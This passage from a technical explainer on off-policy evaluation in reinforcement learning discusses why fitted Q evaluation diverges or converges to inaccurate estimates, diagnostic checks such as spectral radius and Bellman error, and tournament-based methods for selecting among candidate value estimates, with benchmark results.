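| FQE + DR3 | 4 | 1 |
| FQE + DBC | 12 | 0 |
| FQE + ROPE | 5 | 5 |
| FQE + KROPE | 3 | 7 |

All the networks used layer normalisation, yet linear FQE still diverged on 10 datasets when run on features trained by FQE alone. Normalisation can keep a network's training stable without preventing linear FQE from diverging on its final features.

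KROPE had the fewest failures, but it sometimes converged to inaccurate estimates. On one cheetah dataset from a random policy, its error was 1.0, no better than using the random policy's value as the estimate. Every method diverged on two datasets, the Hopper and Walker ones with data only from a half-trained policy. KROPE also diverged on a Walker dataset that included expert data, where ROPE's error was 0.1.

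The original version of ROPE used a function to bound its features. Pavse and colleagues removed this function because it could hide instability, so the five failures were in a modified version of ROPE. KROPE was also less sensitive to tuning. On the two tasks where Pavse and colleagues compared all settings, every KROPE run had an error of at most 1, which no other method achieved.

Behavioural similarity alone does not ensure stability. DBC, an earlier method based on the same idea, diverged on 12 datasets. DBC fits the distances between feature vectors. Adding the same vector to every feature vector leaves these distances unchanged but alters the dot products, on which stability depends.

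### Penalties on feature rank

DR3 and BEER address a different problem, in which a network's features collapse into a few directions during training. DR3 penalises the dot product of the current and next features, φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′). The version in the test penalises the absolute value of this product. BEER argues that an unbounded penalty is harmful and replaces it with a bounded one.

The DR3 penalty is directly linked to stability because the average of these dot products is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σcr. In the two-state example with all records from state 1, changing the feature from (1, 2) to (1, 0) reduces both the penalty and the growth factor to zero, but it also fixes the estimate for state 2 at zero. Successive states usually have similar values, which are harder to represent when the states' features are dissimilar.

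The results fit this explanation. DR3 diverged on only four datasets, but its median error on the other nine was 0.9, hardly better than using the random policy's value. BEER was stable on the small random problems with up to 30 features, but on the control tasks it diverged as often as FQE alone.

### When KROPE's own training diverges

KROPE's loss also bootstraps, so learning the features can fail in the same way as learning the values. Suppose that the network is a linear map E of fixed input features, and that each round fits the similarity targets completely. The matrix Λ = EᵀE determines all the similarities, and one round changes it to

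Λ ← constant + (1/γ) M Λ Mᵀ

where M is FQE's iteration matrix for the input features. This converges if the spectral radius of M is below √γ, whereas FQE on the same inputs only needs it to be below 1. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, γ = 0.9 and 25% of the records from state 1, the error of FQE shrinks by a factor of 0.97 per round. KROPE's similarities grow by a factor of 1.04.

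Pavse and colleagues studied this failure in a four-state example from Feng, Li and Liu (2019). The estimates for the four states are w₁, w₂, 2w₃ and w₃. As in the two-state example, the harmful transition goes from the w₃ state to the 2w₃ state. Pavse and colleagues drew the first record of each pair from a log with many extra transitions from the w₃ state, and varied the log that supplied the second record.

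KROPE's loss diverged when the second log had extra transitions from either state that uses w₃, but not when they came from the w₁ or w₂ state. The FQE loss diverged in every case. A KROPE similarity is a product of two feature vectors, so two harmful transitions double both factors and quadruple the target, while one doubles only one factor.

Pavse and colleagues argue that KROPE should be easier to train than FQE because two randomly paired transitions are both harmful less often than a single transition is. Their rough calculation suggests that KROPE could remain stable when about two thirds of the transitions are harmful, compared with about half for FQE. But the calculation leaves out that a harmful pair causes stronger growth than a single harmful transition. With a linear network and pairs drawn from a single log, this stronger growth outweighs the rarity of harmful pairs, so KROPE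 needs a milder shift than FQE to remain stable.

A more flexible network can avoid the problem. If the inputs identify each state-action pair separately, the spectral radius of M is γ, which is below √γ, so KROPE's training converges. KROPE's advantage in the control tasks may come from this flexibility rather than from the rarity of harmful pairs. To guarantee convergence, Pavse and colleagues suggest replacing the bootstrapped loss with an equivalent minimax problem, as Feng and colleagues did for value functions, though such problems can be hard to optimise.

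## Checking an estimate when the true value is unknown

A remedy that stops divergence keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate can still be far from the true value. A hospital with only its own records cannot compare the two, so it needs to check the estimate using only those records.

### A fixed point far from the best fit

Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, gave an example with two states, each of which leads to either state with equal probability. At γ = 0.99 the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and, in the version he plotted, 1.051 in state 2, so a weight of 1 is wrong by only 0.001 in one state. TD's fixed point, which LSTD computes directly, depends on the mixture of records:

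| Share of records from state 1 | A | Estimate for state 1 (true value 1) | Estimate for state 2 (true value 1.05) | TD and FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.998 | 1.049 | Converge |
| 70% | 0.0006 | 1.31 | 1.38 | Converge |
| 71% | 0.00007 | 3.68 | 3.86 | Converge |
| 71.2% | −0.00003 | −5.27 | −5.54 | Diverge |
| 75% | −0.002 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Diverge |
| 90% | −0.010 | 0.96 | 1.01 | Diverge |

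A is zero at a share of about 71.14%. Near that point the error in the weight is roughly 0.0002/A, where 0.0002 is the feature's small misfit averaged over the data, so halving A doubles the error and the error changes sign when A does. Kolter proved that for any chosen limit, some mixture makes the error exceed it, however small the misfit. A better feature narrows the range of harmful mixtures but doesn't eliminate it. Here the weight is off by more than 1 only for shares between about 70.8% and 71.5%.

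Convergence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. With 71% of the records from state 1, FQE converges to 3.7 times the true values, even with unlimited data. With 90% from state 1, FQE diverges, although LSTD's estimate is within 4% of the true values.

On-policy data rule out such large errors. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the fixed point's root-mean-square error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit. This factor is 100 at γ = 0.99, but the actual ratio is about 2.5 in Kolter's example, where on-policy data come equally from both states.

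Kolter extended the guarantee to off-policy data that meet his contraction condition. The factor becomes (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ). To get κ, the largest density ratio between the data and the policy's long-run distribution is divided by the smallest, and the square root is taken of the result. If 10% of the records come from state 1, κ is 3 and the factor is 397. The condition allows at most 51% of the records to come from state 1, which excludes the harmful mixtures but also many harmless ones.

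### Why a small Bellman error proves little

An obvious check is whether the estimate satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out records. The Bellman error is the estimate for a state-action pair minus its expected bootstrapped target. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, related it to the value error Δ, the estimate minus the true value:

Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

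Value errors of the same sign at successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. If an estimate is 100 too high everywhere and γ is 0.99, its Bellman error is only 1. Value errors of +1 and −1 scattered at random are a hundred times smaller but give about the same average absolute Bellman error. An average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to value errors that average anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 in size, even when the average covers everything the evaluation policy visits.

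Missing records weaken the check further. In the two-state example with rewards of −0.8 and 0.2, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 1 and 2. If all records come from state 1, estimates of −8 for both states give zero Bellman error on the data, because −0.8 + 0.9 × (−8) = −8. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such wrong solutions exist whenever the evaluation policy can reach a state-action pair that is missing from the data.

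They also measured the effect on five simulated robot tasks. Noisy copies of an expert policy collected the data, and two methods then estimated the expert's values. One was FQE. The other, Bellman residual minimisation, is the residual-gradient approach with a single next state, which causes no bias here because the tasks are deterministic. On HalfCheetah the results were:

| Noise in the behaviour policy | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
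|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 49% | 1,219 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |

As the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimisation reduced its Bellman error to almost zero, while its value error grew to 50% of the average true value. On all 25 noisy datasets, the method with the lower Bellman error was the less accurate one.

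The Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error when Fujimoto and colleagues compared functions trained by the same method and tested them on on-policy data. FQE's training loss was no better a guide to the value error than the Bellman error was.

### What an analyst can compute from the log

The simplest test compares the estimate with the **largest and smallest possible returns**. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, every true value lies between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). For GLUCOSE, the insulin-dosing system from the first section, rewards range from −1.1 to 0.2 and γ is 0.67, so the limits are about −3.3 and 0.6. Any estimate outside them is wrong. All four published estimates lie within these limits, but many wrong estimates would too. The test rules out less as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the permitted range is a hundred times as wide as the range of a single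 reward.

The trend over training can give an earlier warning, but slow drift looks like convergence. With 71% of the records from state 1 in Kolter's example, FQE started from zero never changes the weight by more than 0.0003 in a round. It passes the correct weight after about 4,400 rounds and comes within 1% of its wrong fixed point only after about 64,000. Clipping the targets to the possible range stops the growth but also removes the warning. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, with all records from state 1 and targets limited to 10, the weight would stop at 10 instead of the true value, 0.

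**The spectral radius** tests stability more directly. An analyst passes each recorded state-action pair, and each next state paired with the evaluation policy's action, through the trained network and keeps the last hidden layer's outputs as features. Averaging products of these features gives Σcov and Σcr, and from them an estimate of the iteration matrix M. FQE uses the same averages, so by the stability condition of Perdomo and colleagues, the spectral radius of this estimate shows without sampling error whether FQE converges on this log.

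Sampling error matters when the analyst wants to know whether the process that produced the log is stable, or whether more data would help. In the two-state example with 30% of the records from state 1 and γ = 0.9, the true growth factor is 0.987. About one in five samples of 100 records would give an estimate above 1, compared with about one in a hundred samples of 1,000 records.

The estimate can be far too high when there are many features, as in the random-feature simulation by Wang and colleagues, where the true M was zero. Small errors in some matrices can also change the spectral radius a lot. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, which doubles to 1 if the zero becomes 0.025. Recomputing the radius on resampled trajectories roughly shows its spread but does not remove the upward bias.

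The test also applies only to frozen features, while SEEM is the corresponding test for a network during training. Neither test measures accuracy. In Kolter's example, the spectral radius at a share of 71% is 0.99993, which shows only that the iteration is stable.

Feature-dynamics coverage, the measure by Amortila and colleagues, is a better warning of that kind of error because it grows as A approaches zero. If both of Kolter's states are equally likely at the start, the coverage is about 0.9 with on-policy data and about 20,000 at 71%. But it cannot detect a feature that fits the values badly. In the two-state example where the feature is 1 in both states and all records come from state 1, the coverage is only 1, although both estimates are −8 and the true values are 1 and 2.

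**Agreement between FQE and LSTD** shows whether FQE has converged. On the same records and features, FQE started from zero differs from the LSTD solution θ by Mᵏθ after k rounds. A gap that persists means slow convergence, and one that grows means divergence. Once the two agree, comparing them gives no further information about accuracy, because they have the same fixed point. At 71% in Kolter's example, FQE eventually reaches the LSTD estimate of 3.68. Comparing estimates from different features is a stronger check because the features may not fit poorly in the same way, but any gaps in the data still affect all the estimates.

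### Choosing among candidate estimates

Training with different networks, learning rates and stopping times usually produces several estimates. In supervised learning, an analyst would compare the candidate models on held-out data. By the inequality that Jiang and Xie use for this case, 1,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% probability. Value estimates cannot be tested this way because the logged data do not contain the true values. Some methods need less tuning, as KROPE did in its authors' tests, but the analyst still has to choose among the estimates.

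Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, built BVFT, the algorithm mentioned earlier, as a tournament between candidate functions. They designed it for the values of the best possible policy, and Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to a fixed one. To test a candidate f against a rival g, the fixed-policy version works as follows:

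1. Round the values of both functions, and group the state-action pairs for which f has the same rounded value and g does too.
2. In each group, average the bootstrapped targets r + γf(s′, π).
3. Score f by how far its values are from these averages.

Each candidate Q-function's final score is its worst score against any other candidate, and the candidate with the lowest final score is selected. Averaging the targets within groups of state-action pairs reduces the bias from random transitions. The true Q-function scores zero in every comparison, apart from rounding and sampling errors. Every wrong candidate is compared with the true function, using groups on which both are constant. Repeated bootstrapping with such groups is a contraction, so with enough coverage only the true function can score zero in that comparison.

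Suppose the candidates for the two-state example are the true values (1, 2) and the wrong estimates (−8, −8). The two states form separate groups because their true values differ. The wrong candidate's targets are −8 and −7, so it fits state 1 exactly and is off by 1 in state 2. The tournament rejects it if the log includes state 2; otherwise the two candidates tie.

The guarantee holds only if at least one candidate is close to the true value function and the data meet the strict coverage condition on transitions described earlier. Xie and Jiang also proved only a slow convergence rate, at which halving the error takes 16 times as many records.

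Zhang and Jiang tested the original version on Atari games and classic control problems. It almost always ranked policies better than the squared TD error did, and sometimes needed only a twentieth of the data that FQE-based selection used. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions, where the candidate value functions were often poor. These tests measured how good the chosen policies were, not how accurate a value estimate was for a fixed policy.

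LSTD-Tournament, by Liu and colleagues, avoids the grouping by treating two candidates as the two features of a linear estimate. If one of them is the true Q-function, the class is realizable, with a weight of 1 on that candidate and 0 on the other. LSTD's equations can then test each candidate. For many candidates, the score is

score of Qᵢ = largest value over k of | average of Qₖ(s, a) [ Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π) ] |

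and the lowest score wins. With half of the records from each state in the two-state example, the true candidate scores 0 and the wrong one scores 4. Random variation in the next state cancels in the average, whereas squaring each TD error would turn it into a bias.

The guarantee assumes that the true Q-function is among the candidates. The error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records. But the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the matrix A built from the true Q-function and another candidate, so it becomes useless near a singular mixture like Kolter's or when two candidates are almost identical.

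Liu and colleagues tested the method on Hopper with 15 candidates, each computed in a simulator with different gravity or noise, and 3,200 recorded transitions. LSTD-Tournament selected most reliably. Some other methods occasionally beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed. BVFT mostly performed about as well as the squared TD error, which it reduces to when each group contains a single record. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because similar candidates give similar answers and very different ones are easy to tell apart. All the methods became less accurate as the candidates' distance from the truth increased.

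*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) describes pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), a newer tournament that allows for candidates that are all somewhat wrong. PBV multiplies the TD error of Qᵢ by the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ instead of by Qₖ. If Qⱼ is the true function, this difference is the error of Qᵢ. A penalty that grows with the square of the difference keeps a poor Qⱼ from distorting the score.

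PBV's guarantee holds even when candidates are nearly identical, but only if the data satisfy a condition that can fail under distribution shift. On-policy data always satisfy this condition, as do data whose one-step shift is limited strongly enough. A weighted version of PBV removes the condition but requires estimating density ratios.

### Benchmark results

In 2021, Fu and colleagues published a benchmark for deep off-policy evaluation. It provides fixed policies to evaluate on standard logged datasets. Fujimoto and colleagues cite it among several studies in which FQE succeeded. Their own tests covered five robot tasks and used logs from noisy copies of the evaluated policy, which is a favourable setting. FQE's value error was 3% to 13% at a noise level of 0.1 and 10% to 30% at 0.5.

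The 2026 comparison by van der Laan and colleagues used the benchmark's policies with more varied data. It covered four simulated robots, five datasets for each, from random to expert, and 11 evaluation policies, which makes 220 cases. For each case they trained 60 FQE estimates with different networks, learning rates and training lengths. They also reran the Hopper test of Liu and colleagues. The average errors in the policy's value were:

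| Selector | Hopper, main data | Hopper, poor coverage | 2021 benchmark policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The Hopper errors are in units of return, while those in the last column are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies' values on the same robot. An average error of 0.6 there is too large to rank most of the policies. The four tournament methods are also nearly equal in that column, although they differ clearly on Hopper, possibly because the Hopper candidates include the true Q-function, while the 60 FQE estimates may all be inaccurate, leaving no good one to select.

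Weighting made almost no difference on the standard datasets. It helped when the data overlapped more with the evaluation policy. In a further test where that policy had collected about a tenth of the trajectories, weighted PBV had the lowest average error at every sample size.
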